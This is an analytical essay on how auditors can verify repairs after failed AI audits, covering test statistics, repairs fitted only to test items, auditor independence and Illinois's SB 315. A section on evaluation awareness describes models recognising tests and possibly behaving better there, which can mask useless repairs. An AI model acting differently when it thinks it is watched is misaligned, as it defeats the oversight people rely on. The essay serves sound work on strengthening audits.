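If a developer runs its repaired system 50 times and sees no failures, the result is weak evidence that the failure rate is below 2%. If the system fails at a rate *p* and each run is independent of the others, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is 2%, the chance of 50 clean runs is 36%.

Statisticians commonly ask for 95% confidence, which here means that a system at or above the limit would pass the test no more than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives an upper bound of roughly 3/*n*. After 50 clean runs, the failure rate could still be about 6%. The exact formula gives these requirements:

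| Claim about the failure rate | Clean runs needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| Below 2% | 149 |
| Below 1% | 299 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 |
| Below 0.01% | 29,956 |

Lowering the limit tenfold takes about ten times as many runs. A developer can automate 3,000 attempts to get past a filter, but it could hardly run 3,000 agent tasks that each take several days. For failures that would be catastrophic even once in a million runs, testing alone cannot provide enough evidence. The developer also has to limit the damage a failure could do, for example by isolating the system.

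A test that allows no failures can also reject good systems. In the hypothetical filter example, where the limit is 2%, a repaired filter that let through only 1% of prohibited requests would have a 22% chance of stopping all 149 test requests. A longer test can allow some failures without becoming easier for bad systems to pass. If the auditor sends 1,000 requests and allows up to 12 failures, a filter that lets through 2% has about a 4% chance of passing, while one that lets through 1% has about a 79% chance.

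The monitoring plan sets a pass mark of 388 out of 400, or 97%, for the same reason, although its target is 95%. A monitor with a true catch rate of 95% would reach 388 about 4% of the time. If the pass mark were 380, a monitor slightly below the target could pass by luck nearly half the time.

These calculations assume that the developer takes the test once. A system that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure, but a 51% chance of doing so at least once in 14 fresh tests. The plan should therefore require the developer to report every attempt and to change something before trying again. It should also fix the number of runs in advance, so that nobody can stop the test when the results happen to look good.

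### Comparing before and after

Sometimes the auditor wants to know whether a repair made any difference, even if the system has not yet reached its target. Suppose the hypothetical developer retrains its agents to respect their permissions. The agents exceeded their permissions in 24 of 400 test runs (6%) before the retraining and in 8 of 400 (2%) afterwards.

The drop is 4 percentage points, but another 800 runs would give a slightly different result. The standard error, which measures this random variation, is √(0.06 × 0.94 ÷ 400 + 0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 400), or about 1.4 points. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% interval from about 1.3 to 6.7 points. The whole interval is above zero, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop.

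With only 100 runs before the repair and 100 after, the same rates would mean 6 failures and then 2. The confidence interval would run from a 1.4-point increase to a 9.4-point drop, so the auditor couldn't rule out no change. The repair might still have worked, but the test would be too small to show it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 6% to 2%, the developer needs roughly 370 runs before the repair and 370 after. It should calculate this before setting the deadline, because the tests may take longer than the repair.

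If the plan required a failure rate below 2%, 8 failures in 400 runs would not be enough, because the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3.6%. The developer would have good evidence that the retraining helped, but not that it brought the rate below the limit.

The measure also has to be chosen beforehand. If a developer tracks 20 unrelated measures and its repair has no effect, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will show a convincing improvement by luck. A developer that could choose its measure afterwards could therefore often report an improvement that its repair didn't cause.

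### Runs that are not independent

The formulas above assume that runs are independent, which is often wrong for AI systems. For example, a developer might test its agents on 30 tasks, repeat each task ten times, and see no failures in 300 runs. If an agent nearly always does the same thing when it repeats a task, those runs provide little more evidence than 30 runs would. The upper bound on the failure rate is then close to 10%, not the 1% that the formulas give for 300 runs.

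Real cases usually fall between these extremes. Statisticians estimate how similar the repeats are on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical) and divide the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1) × similarity, where *m* is the number of repeats per task. With ten repeats and a similarity of 0.5, the 300 runs give about as much information as 55 independent ones, and the bound is about 5.5%. More repeats would add little, so the developer should write more tasks instead.

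Agents that can communicate are even less independent. In the Hugging Face intrusion, the agents shared a message board, so one message could change what hundreds of them did. Counting each attacker as a separate failure, or each agent on a day without an attack as a separate success, would be a mistake. For systems like this, the sensible unit to count is the whole group of agents, and a developer can test far fewer groups than agents.

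### Severity and side effects

A simple count gives a harmless slip the same weight as a stolen password. Suppose 4 of the 24 violations before the retraining were severe, and 5 of the 8 afterwards were. The total would have fallen by two-thirds even though severe violations increased.

One response is to weight each violation by its severity. If a severe violation counts as ten minor ones, the score goes from 60 to 53, a drop of 12%. If it counts as only two, the score goes from 28 to 13, a drop of 54%. The developer could make the same repair look modest or impressive by choosing different weights, so somebody should set the weights before the test.

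Even with a fairly weighted score, a developer can offset severe violations by reducing minor ones. It's safer to give severe failures their own limit, much as a defence contractor under CMMC cannot offset a serious weakness with a high total score. Chan and colleagues similarly propose that developers report defects, and the time it takes to discover them, separately for each level of severity. But severe failures are rare, and a change from 4 to 5 in 400 runs could easily be due to chance, so the developer may have to write extra tests aimed only at severe failures.

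A plan should also pair its main target with a limit on the most likely side effect, because a repair can make something else worse. A filter that blocked every request would stop all the prohibited ones, but it would make the product useless to customers, and staff would soon look for ways to switch it off. If a monitor raised an alarm on every run, it would catch everything, but the people who answer the alarms would learn to ignore them.

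That limit needs its own statistical test. Suppose the old filter wrongly blocked 12 of 400 legitimate requests and the new one blocks 18. The 95% interval for the change runs from 1.1 points better to 4.1 points worse, so the developer could truthfully report no significant change even though the new filter might be wrongly blocking more than twice as many legitimate requests as before. If the plan allowed a worsening of at most 2 points, this test would be too small to show that the repair stayed within that limit.

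### Repairs that fit only the test

These calculations are valid only if the test resembles what the developer cares about. A developer can break that resemblance by training on the test, even without meaning to cheat. Suppose an auditor tries 200 prohibited requests, gets 28 of them past a filter and hands over the list. Engineers then train the filter on those 28 requests. It now lets through only 2 of the original 200, but it lets through 24 of 200 new requests written by other testers, so it has improved very little beyond the auditor's examples.

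Gomez and colleagues suggest that the auditor check for this kind of narrow repair by reviewing the full records of earlier attacks and verifying that the fixes address root causes rather than specific prompts. For example, if testers disguised a request by translating it into Welsh, a repair that blocked only that Welsh sentence would pass a repeat of the test, so the auditor should also try other languages and other requests.

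Withholding some of the evidence from the developer would also help. The auditor could give the developer 14 of the 28 successful requests to diagnose the failure and keep the rest for the acceptance test. If the repaired filter blocked only the first 14, the repair would be too narrow. But requests by the same testers tend to share a style, so a filter could learn that style and block both halves. Testers who have not seen the earlier attacks are a better guide to what a new attacker would find.

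If a developer uses a new test after repairing a system, a lower failure rate could mean that the test is easier. The developer can check this by running the new test on both the old system and the repaired one, as long as it has kept the old system. Brundage and colleagues add that tests should have "ecological validity", meaning they resemble the conditions of real use.

Automated testing has a similar weakness, because developers often use one AI model to grade another. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that the evaluators in Anthropic's assessment of that model came largely from the same model family, so their agreement might reflect shared assumptions. The critique argues that some conclusions were more confident than the methods justified, not that the model is unsafe. A remediation plan should therefore have people or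 unrelated models check a sample of the grades.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave better in a test because it can tell that it is in one. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. They measure it by showing a model transcripts from tests and from real use and asking which is which. The usual score, AUROC, is the chance that the model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives a score of 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

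Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement in 2025, testing nine frontier models on 1,000 transcripts. The highest score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent tasks. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports those figures and adds a measurement of 12 models on 746 transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested from each company scored higher than that company's older models.

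These scores show what a model can do when asked directly, which Li and colleagues treat as an upper limit on what it would notice unprompted. The scores depend on the model answering honestly, which nobody has tested. The real conversations came from public collections, which may differ from any company's traffic. Despite these limits, the finding that newer models do better is worrying for remediation, because the repaired system will often be a newer model than the one that failed.

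A transcript in which a model never mentions being tested is weak evidence that the model did not know. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six openly available models and found that simple statistical probes of their internal activity could distinguish tests from ordinary conversations with an AUROC above 0.7. But when the researchers gave the models 1,000 prompts from an honesty test, at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness. The internal signal also did little to predict which answers would mention a test.

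Frontier developers report the same difficulty. Anthropic describes the rates of evaluation awareness in its Mythos 5 model as significant and "not always verbalized". Heidari and colleagues recount another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable. An auditor in that position should treat an acceptance test as inconclusive, even if the model passed.

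The evidence is less clear on whether recognising a test changes how models behave. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link models' remarks about being tested to more refusals and inflated safety scores. It also cites Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), who altered a model's internal representation of being tested and found that its compliance with harmful requests changed. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Knecht and colleagues found little effect on behaviour when reasoning models said they were being tested. A model might notice a test and mention it without changing its behaviour.

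A useless repair can look successful even if the model recognises only some of the tests. Suppose a model breaks the rules in 10% of runs when it believes they are real and never when it recognises a test. Before the repair, it recognises 20% of the tests, so it fails 8% of them. The repair does nothing to make it safer, but the new version recognises 80% of the tests, so it fails only 2%. With 400 runs of each version, the improvement would be statistically convincing, and more runs would make the result more precise without correcting the error. Such a large rise in test recognition is plausible. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported an increase of that size in how often the model mentioned being tested, over the course of its training.

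Li and colleagues recommend that developers report evaluation awareness alongside safety results. In a remediation plan, the developer should measure it before and after the repair, because a rise would cast doubt on the improvement. Setting a target for how rarely the model mentions being tested would be unwise, since the developer could meet it by training the model not to mention it. Another option is to adjust the model's internal activity so that it behaves in a test as it does with real users. Hua and colleagues (2025) did this with a model they had trained to behave differently when it recognised a test. An auditor who can only send the model questions cannot use this method, because it requires access to the model's internals.

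The most direct way to make a test look less like a test is to use data from real use. Williams and colleagues proposed in 2025 that testers take a real conversation, delete the last answer and have the new model write its own. Because the request comes from a real user, it contains fewer clues that the model is being tested. But Li and colleagues found that the model that wrote the earlier answers still affected how test-like a conversation looked, even after testers had replaced its last nine messages. They advise testers to use conversations with models from the same family as the one being tested.

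Developers can also count failures after release and compare them with the test results. If agents break the rules in 2% of tests and 9% of similar real tasks, the tests are a poor guide to real use, whatever the reason. Privacy rules may limit this monitoring, and rare failures can take months to appear. Users also bear the harm while the developer collects data, so a cautious plan would start with a limited release and keep the interim restriction on the riskiest uses.

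Even a sound result can go out of date as the system changes, so an acceptance test should name the model version and safeguards it covers. Gomez and colleagues expect assurance about a model's behaviour to become outdated quickly and assurance about governance to last much longer, because companies change their decision-making structures less often.

### Findings that resist numbers

An auditor might find that a board did not properly oversee a risky release, or that a company had a poor safety culture, in which staff did not feel able to raise concerns or managers ignored them. A developer can easily set numerical targets for these problems, such as four board meetings a year or a staff survey score of 80%, but it can meet those targets without fixing the problems. The board may meet four times without asking any questions, and employees who fear their managers may give positive survey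 answers.

To assess the board, the auditor can look at how it handled particular decisions. Gomez and colleagues suggest reading the unredacted minutes of board and risk committee meetings to see whether any release went ahead despite unresolved safety concerns or dissent. They also suggest looking for documented cases in which the company's safety framework stopped or substantially changed a decision. If there are none in three years, the framework may have had no influence, or no risky proposal may have come up.

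For example, a remediation plan could replace "improve board oversight" with a requirement that the risk committee receive the full safety results ten days before deciding on each of the next four major releases, and that the minutes record its questions, the answers and any dissent. The auditor would then interview the committee members separately and ask them to explain the main remaining risk and why they accepted it, which members who had only signed the papers would struggle to do.

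The number of halted releases would be a bad target, because a company could meet it by proposing a reckless release and then cancelling it. Meeting minutes are also imperfect evidence, since people who know an auditor will read them may write them for the auditor. Interviews and older emails can show whether the discussion was real.

To measure safety culture, the auditor could pick ten concerns that staff raised in the past year and find out who read each one, how long they took, and what changed. The auditor could also ask employees, in confidence, about concerns they decided not to raise, because those leave no record. Brundage and colleagues recommend periodic in-depth assessments of governance and safety culture, with automated monitoring for things that change quickly. A culture is unlikely to change within a 90-day deadline, so the plan might set an early date for a new reporting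 channel and schedule a review of the culture a year later.

A judgement can have a pass mark without being a measurement, as in the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose. The auditor questions the responsible staff much as examiners question a doctoral student, and the staff may not use AI to answer. They need a deep understanding of the design and of how the code behaves, but they don't have to explain the model's inner workings beyond what the industry understands. An independent auditor grades the answers against a minimum, and the company can appeal.

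A plan could use a similar method for other findings, with the questions and the passing standard agreed beforehand. Two auditors could grade the same interviews separately. If they often disagreed, the standard would be too vague to close a finding.

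## Checking the fix and closing the finding

In the summer of 2026, researchers from METR and Redwood Research found flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards. METR and Redwood had not verified those fixes when they published their summary in October, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The fixes may well work, but the public has to rely on OpenAI's claim until someone outside the company checks them.

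### From the developer's notice to the auditor's decision

Verification begins when the owner of the repair tells the auditor it is complete. The notice should identify the repaired build, explain the change and list any earlier attempts that failed. The auditor can then record a digital fingerprint of the build to confirm that nobody alters it during the check.

The auditor next carries out a limited re-audit of the failed finding and anything the repair might have affected. Repeating the whole audit could take months and would delay a repair that works. But retesting only the failed item, as CMMC assessors do, can miss new problems. In the invented filter example, a stronger filter might slow the chatbot so much that engineers let some customers bypass it, so the auditor should check which requests go through the filter.

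The auditor then repeats the original test and adds new variants of its requests that the developer's engineers have not seen. The fix has failed if the original requests still get through, and it is too narrow if only the new ones do.

Neither test shows whether staff can still change a filter after testing it. Ten real releases with matching build numbers would provide good evidence, but the developer cannot make them under the auditor's restrictions. The auditor could instead stage practice releases, alter the filter after the test in some of them, and check whether the deployment software blocks those builds.

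Finally, the auditor makes a written decision and, if the repair has passed, lifts the restrictions. For a serious fault, it would be sensible to lift them in stages, starting with a small group of users, because real attackers may try things that the auditor did not.

### The six states of a comprehension audit

Bodkin and colleagues work out much of this procedure in their October 2026 proposal for comprehension audits, which test whether staff understand the research they directed AI systems to do. They concede that the grading rules are immature, and no developer has yet piloted the scheme, but its six states would suit most kinds of finding.

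| State | When it applies | Effect on the affected work |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Staff show adequate understanding of everything the auditors examine | None, though the auditors may make optional recommendations |
| Conditional pass | There is a gap in a less important part | The responsible manager must close the gap by a deadline |
| Failure | There is a significant gap in something important | Releases that depend on the work pause, and a named executive must deliver the repair by a deadline |
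| Unable to assess | The audit meeting does not take place within the permitted time | The same restrictions as for a failure, until the meeting happens |
| Appeal pending | Staff or their managers dispute the report | Existing restrictions stay in place |
| Remediation verified | The auditors have checked the repair | The restrictions end |

A failure goes to an executive because the repair may disrupt several teams, and a manager in one team could not order the others to wait. Because of the "unable to assess" state, a developer gains nothing by postponing the meeting. Restrictions stay in place during an appeal so that developers have no reason to appeal just to buy time. This is hard on a team that turns out to be right, so whoever hears the appeal has to decide quickly.

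An audit review board hears appeals. It could be a regulator if audits were mandatory, an accrediting body if they were voluntary, or the developer's own oversight team. The last option is by far the weakest because the company would be ruling on a finding against itself.

The proposal includes a fictional example, drafted by an AI model and edited by the authors. A team has built software that runs experiments and automatically promotes the best version of a model for other teams to use. The team leader tells the auditor that the software ignores runs that end early. A colleague then reads the code and finds that these runs receive the median score for every test they missed, so an unfinished run could beat a finished one, though nobody knows whether that has happened.

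The team fails. To reach "remediation verified", it must correct the scoring, show that it now understands the software, and find out whether any unfinished run was promoted. A remediation plan can easily omit that last task. Repairing the software would prevent future errors, but other teams might already be using a model that should not have been promoted.

### One finding from failure to closure

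The invented filter case shows how a finding could move through these states. On March 1, the auditor asks the release team for a meeting within ten days. The team postpones it, so on March 11 the finding's state changes to "unable to assess" and the next release goes on hold.

The meeting takes place on March 14, and the auditor reports a failure on March 20. Three releases went out with untested filters, and 28 of the auditor's 200 prohibited requests (14%) got past one of those filters. The chief product officer takes responsibility for the repair and has 90 days, until June 18, to finish it.

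A week later, the company appeals. It argues that 8 of the 28 requests were legitimate questions about software flaws that were already public. The state changes to "appeal pending" and releases stay on hold. On April 10, the review board accepts the argument, which leaves 20 successes out of 192, or about 10%. That is still roughly five times the developer's 2% limit, so the board corrects the figure, upholds the failure and leaves the deadline unchanged.

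On May 8, the product officer reports that the repair is complete. The filter now blocks all 192 of the original requests, and the deployment software rejects all five builds the auditor altered. But 70 of 1,000 new requests get through, and the acceptance test allows only 12. The engineers had trained the filter on the requests the auditor gave them, so it blocks those more reliably than new ones.

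The scheme has no separate state for a failed re-test, so the finding remains a failure. The auditor records that the developer has repaired the release process but not the filter. The developer then does not have to repair the release process again, although the auditor should still confirm later that it works.

The engineers retrain the filter on a much wider range of attacks, and the officer gives a second notice on June 8. The auditor writes 1,000 new requests because the developer has learned from the previous set. This time 9 get through, and the filter does not block too many legitimate requests. On June 12, the state becomes "remediation verified" and releases resume.

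The closing report should mention both attempts, because a second try roughly doubles the chance that a filter at the 2% limit passes by luck.

The three-month hold on releases could cost a frontier developer a lot of money. By June, the company would be under intense pressure to get the finding closed, and some of that pressure would reach the auditor.

### How long a closure lasts

The June 12 decision applies to one build, which will be out of date in early July if the developer updates its system every three weeks. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that the same input can produce different outputs depending on the model version, its settings or chance, so a system that passed last month may behave differently today.

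Even a small risk per update adds up. If each update has a 5% chance of bringing the fault back, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of the 17 updates in a year does so is about 58% (1 − 0.95^17).

Brundage and colleagues recommend that every audit conclusion state its assumptions and the conditions under which it is valid, and lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. For the hypothetical filter, the closure might cover the tested build and its settings, only in the public chatbot and only while the deployment software still blocks untested builds. It might also expire on a fixed date, in case something changes that nobody thought to list.

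Rechecking everything after every change would be impractical. Brundage and colleagues propose combining periodic assessments, automated monitoring, and reviews after major events, such as a new release or a serious incident. The table applies this combination to the filter. Its entries are illustrative, except for the two-month period, which Bodkin and colleagues suggest for important systems.

| What changes | What the auditor checks |
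|---|---|
| A new build uses the same model and filter | An automated test with a secret set of requests, before release |
| The developer retrains the filter or replaces the model behind the chatbot | The full acceptance test, with unseen requests |
| The chatbot gains the ability to run code or browse the web | Whether the old requests still cover the main dangers, followed by a new test |
| An attacker gets past the filter and causes serious harm | An immediate review, with the earlier restrictions back in force |
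| The only engineer who understands the release software leaves | Whether a successor understands it within two months |

When a closure lapses, nobody knows whether the fault has returned, so a lapse is closest to "unable to assess". Treating every lapse as a failure could make the public less safe, because a developer that found a new weakness might delay an urgent patch to keep its closure. A better rule would let the developer ship the patch at once and have the auditor check it within a few days.

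Automatic lapse also depends on the auditor learning about the change. A developer that decided for itself which changes were important would have a reason to call most of them minor. The auditor could avoid relying on that judgement by comparing the fingerprint of the live build with the one in the closing report. This would still miss changes in users' behaviour, which can happen while the system stays the same.

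### When the verifier has something to lose

An auditor that depends on fees from the developer it audits may hesitate to keep a finding open. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, give the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts and ignored signs of fraud. An AI auditor could also hold shares in the developer or hope for a job there.

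An auditor that refuses payment from a developer still depends on that developer for access. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, California Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Follow-up verification makes this dependence worse, because an auditor that loses access after reporting a failure cannot check whether the developer fixed it.

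The terms of access can also limit what a verifier may publish. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements letting Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire assess parts of its safety work from inside the company. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI may not demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

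Critics find the access too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Assessors checking a fix need to talk to employees because engineers often know about workarounds that never appear in official documents.

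A different conflict arises when the auditor recommended the repair. If the auditor had told the invented developer to install a particular filter, the auditor would be embarrassed to report in May that it did not work. ISO/IEC 17021-1 avoids this by forbidding auditors to suggest solutions. Bodkin and colleagues accept more of the risk, because their auditors specify the required remediation and then check it.

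Goodfire's role at OpenAI raises a similar difficulty. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's researchers will help monitor and debug training runs, and that the "primary audience" for the work is OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will also publish its findings. This work may make the models safer, but Goodfire would be badly placed to judge a repair it had helped design.

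Bringing in a new auditor for the follow-up would solve this but lose what the first one had learned. A reasonable compromise would be for the original auditor to explain the fault, while someone who had no part in the recommendation writes the new tests and decides whether to close the finding. Bodkin and colleagues include some safeguards of this kind. Auditors rotate between teams, and the review board can assign a separate group to conduct a new audit after an appeal.

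### Rules on independence

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve organisations, published AEF-1 in December 2025. It is a voluntary standard with a checklist that evaluators can use to show they had enough independence, access and transparency. One condition is that the evaluated company did not exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Early adopters include METR, SecureBio and Transluce, a non-profit research group. According to its *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum.

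The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) says that frontier developers should not own or govern their evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on the findings. Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture would be hard to reconcile with the condition on other business, because Accenture also promotes Anthropic's tools. The Forum published an open letter on September 18, 2026, which more than 200 people have signed.

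The letter permits ordinary fees, but it also calls for funding that would continue after an unflattering report and for protection against retaliatory lawsuits. These protections are still only requests to the developers, but they would be especially valuable to an auditor deciding whether to reject a repair.

A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, covers the bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. It adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1, including requirements for what auditors must know. It should make certification more competent, but the organisation seeking the certificate still normally chooses and pays the certification body.

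The European Commission is working on a system that would score outside evaluators of the most capable models on their qualifications and independence. An evaluator would need relevant expertise and freedom from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The Commission's AI Office presented a proposal to experts in July 2026 and in October published a report on the discussion. The Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes the report as the office's current views, which may change. California's AB 1405 will add its own rules for auditors.

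Scoring auditors on their independence could be more useful than just labeling them independent or dependent. An auditor with a minor past connection to a developer might be acceptable for a routine check but not for deciding whether to lift restrictions on a dangerous model. Combining independence and expertise into one score would be a mistake, though, because outstanding expertise could then hide a serious conflict of interest.

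### Bak-Coleman's criticism of AEF-1

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman doubts that the Forum's members are independent enough to begin with. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he traces links between AI companies, the billionaires who invest in them, the charities those billionaires fund, and the evaluators those charities support. Staff also move between these organisations. He asks how people would react if oil companies had similar ties to the groups that assessed them.

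He uses the test in METR's own policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details of a conflict would trust the assessment materially less. By that test, an evaluator can have a problem even if all its staff are honest. But sharing funders is a much weaker connection than being paid by the auditee, and it doesn't show that any particular assessment was wrong.

After that essay, people involved with the Forum pointed Bak-Coleman to AEF-1, and he responded with a more specific critique, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026). He objects that AEF-1's checklist covers only whether evaluation staff work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time. It misses people who recently left the developer, finished a consulting job for it or are discussing a job there. By comparison, the scientific journal PNAS treats interests from the previous 48 months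 as relevant.

One of Bak-Coleman's examples is METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026. A member of the evaluation team was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the answer to the question about simultaneous employment was "No". That answer was accurate, and METR disclosed the talks in its own report, which is Bak-Coleman's source, so the example shows a gap in the checklist more than any concealment by METR. AEF-1's general requirement to disclose potential conflicts should cover a job offer, but a direct question about job offers would be harder to overlook.

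Bak-Coleman also notes that AEF-1 bars control by the company under evaluation but does not expressly bar control by a competitor. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would allow the assessment to continue. Nothing public indicates that Anthropic controls Goodfire. Unlike the usual conflict of interest, a competitor's influence would probably push an assessor to keep findings open too long.

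He also argues that AEF-1 is too lenient about family, friends and colleagues, does not address the pressure to preserve future access, and lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The Forum does not appear to have published a reply, but it conceded in its September letter that far more work was needed to make embedded evaluation effective.

Most of the gaps in disclosure would be easy to close, but excluding everyone with a past connection would rule out many of the people with the right skills, who learned them at AI companies. Bak-Coleman cites a compromise used by two American heart associations, which let an expert with a relevant tie join the discussion of a medical guideline but not vote on the recommendations that the tie affects. In an AI audit, a former employee of the developer could similarly help to design the re-test while somebody else decided whether to close the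 finding.

### Who pays for the check

Koivula and Tlaie propose that frontier developers pay into a common fund that would select and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They calculated in 2025 that this would be roughly $10–50 million per company. Based on Brundage and colleagues' cost estimates, even $10 million would pay for at least 16 audits a year at AAL-1, the lowest assurance level.

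An independent non-profit would run the fund, and assessors who worked with a single company would rotate after a set period. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists also favours pooled payment, with governments contributing. She compares the current arrangement to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. Anthropic has endorsed the idea of pooling, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

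| Who pays | Who chooses the auditor | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer | It can replace an auditor that refuses to close findings |
| A fund that all developers pay into | The fund | Developers may stop contributing, or gain influence over the fund |
| Charitable donors | Usually the donor or the auditor | The money may run out, and donors may own shares in AI companies |
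| The government | A regulator | Budgets may be too small to attract experts, and politicians may interfere |

Paying auditors from a pooled fund looks better than having developers pay them directly, because no single developer could punish an auditor by withholding its fee. An experiment with factory auditors in Gujarat, India, tested a related change. But if the fund were voluntary, a developer would still control access and could refuse to readmit an auditor that had rejected its fix. Changing who pays would therefore achieve only part of what is needed. Bodkin and colleagues regard mandatory audits, with no right for the developer to select the auditor, as a strong protection.

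### Too few people to do the work

Very few organisations can do this work. The European Commission selected 20 for its July workshop after a public call, and experts from 19 attended. Some of their teams are very small. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for the three-week review of its monitoring, and Apollo's new assessment involves six people for four months. Certification is concentrated too, since Schellman certified both Anthropic and OpenAI against ISO/IEC 42001.

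The small number of frontier developers makes it harder for auditors to stay independent. An auditor that loses one of them as a client may have only a handful left. Developers also worry that evaluators could leak secrets to competitors, which gives them a reason to restrict access for anyone who works for several companies.

Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of their scheme would need two auditors working full-time for about three months. The auditors would conduct at least 22 audits in around 1,000 hours, or 45 hours per audit. If developers failed 10% of the audits, only about two audits would need a full follow-up. At that rate, checking repairs would add little to the time spent finding the faults, although repeated checks after model updates could soon add much more.

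Strict rules on who may verify a fix would also quickly leave few eligible organisations. Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire already have roles at OpenAI, so requiring a different body to check every repair would exclude some of the most obvious candidates. For now, it would be more practical to require a different person within the same organisation for most findings, and a second organisation only for failures that could cause severe harm. Developers could also book the follow-up when they commission the original audit, so that a finished repair does not wait months to be tested.

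## What law and voluntary agreements require after a failed AI audit

In the hypothetical filter case, releases stopped for three months because the audit scheme required it. None of the laws and agreements discussed here would have stopped those releases automatically. Illinois will require large developers to undergo audits and publish the results, but not to fix what the auditor finds. The European Commission can order fixes, but it does not have to act on a failed audit. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 comes closest to promising that companies will fix what their auditors find.

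### Illinois: a compulsory audit without a compulsory repair

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, making Illinois the first state to require third-party AI audits, according to DLA Piper (2026). Under the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor examines whether a developer complies with Section 10. That section requires the developer to publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor might test a model to see whether the developer kept a promise in its framework, but the act does not require a general test of the model's safety.

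The audit is also not required to cover the act's duties to report safety incidents to the state and to protect whistleblowers, which are in other sections. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the audit slightly more broadly, as covering the act's obligations.

SB 315 uses the same computing power and revenue thresholds as California's SB 53. A developer above them must hire an auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first reports could arrive in late 2028 or even 2029.

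The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10. The report must describe and explain any material deviation, along with any recommendations for improving the developer's policies and processes. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including the authority it gives the senior staff responsible for them. The explanation of a deviation is close to what GAO calls the cause, but the auditor does not have to estimate the effect.

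After the audit, the developer must publish the report and keep a copy. The act does not require it to accept any recommendation, write a remediation plan or let anyone check a fix. By contrast, the EU's Digital Services Act requires an audited platform to justify not following any of its auditor's recommendations.

The legal pressure to repair is indirect. The act requires a developer to follow its own framework, so a developer that promised its filter would let through at most 2% of prohibited requests is in breach of state law if the filter lets through 14%. It remains in breach until it fixes the filter or loosens the framework. It can loosen the framework by publishing the new version and a justification within 30 days, but this would not erase the earlier violation.

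The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* points out that developers already have to account for the audits when they build their compliance programmes. But the penalties are small for companies of this size. The maximum for the three untested releases in the filter case would be $1 million if a court treated them as one violation, or $7 million if it counted them separately and treated two as repeat violations. For a developer just above the $500 million revenue threshold, those sums are 0.2% and 1.4% of a year's revenue.

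A developer might well decide that paying the penalty is cheaper than delaying a major release, although a public court case would also harm its reputation. The penalty section provides only for money, so the attorney general cannot use it to halt a release or order a repair, though the act leaves remedies under other laws intact. From January 1, 2027, large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the state before they develop or operate a frontier model there. A failed audit does not affect this filing, so the requirement works as a register rather than a licence.

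### What Illinois officials will see

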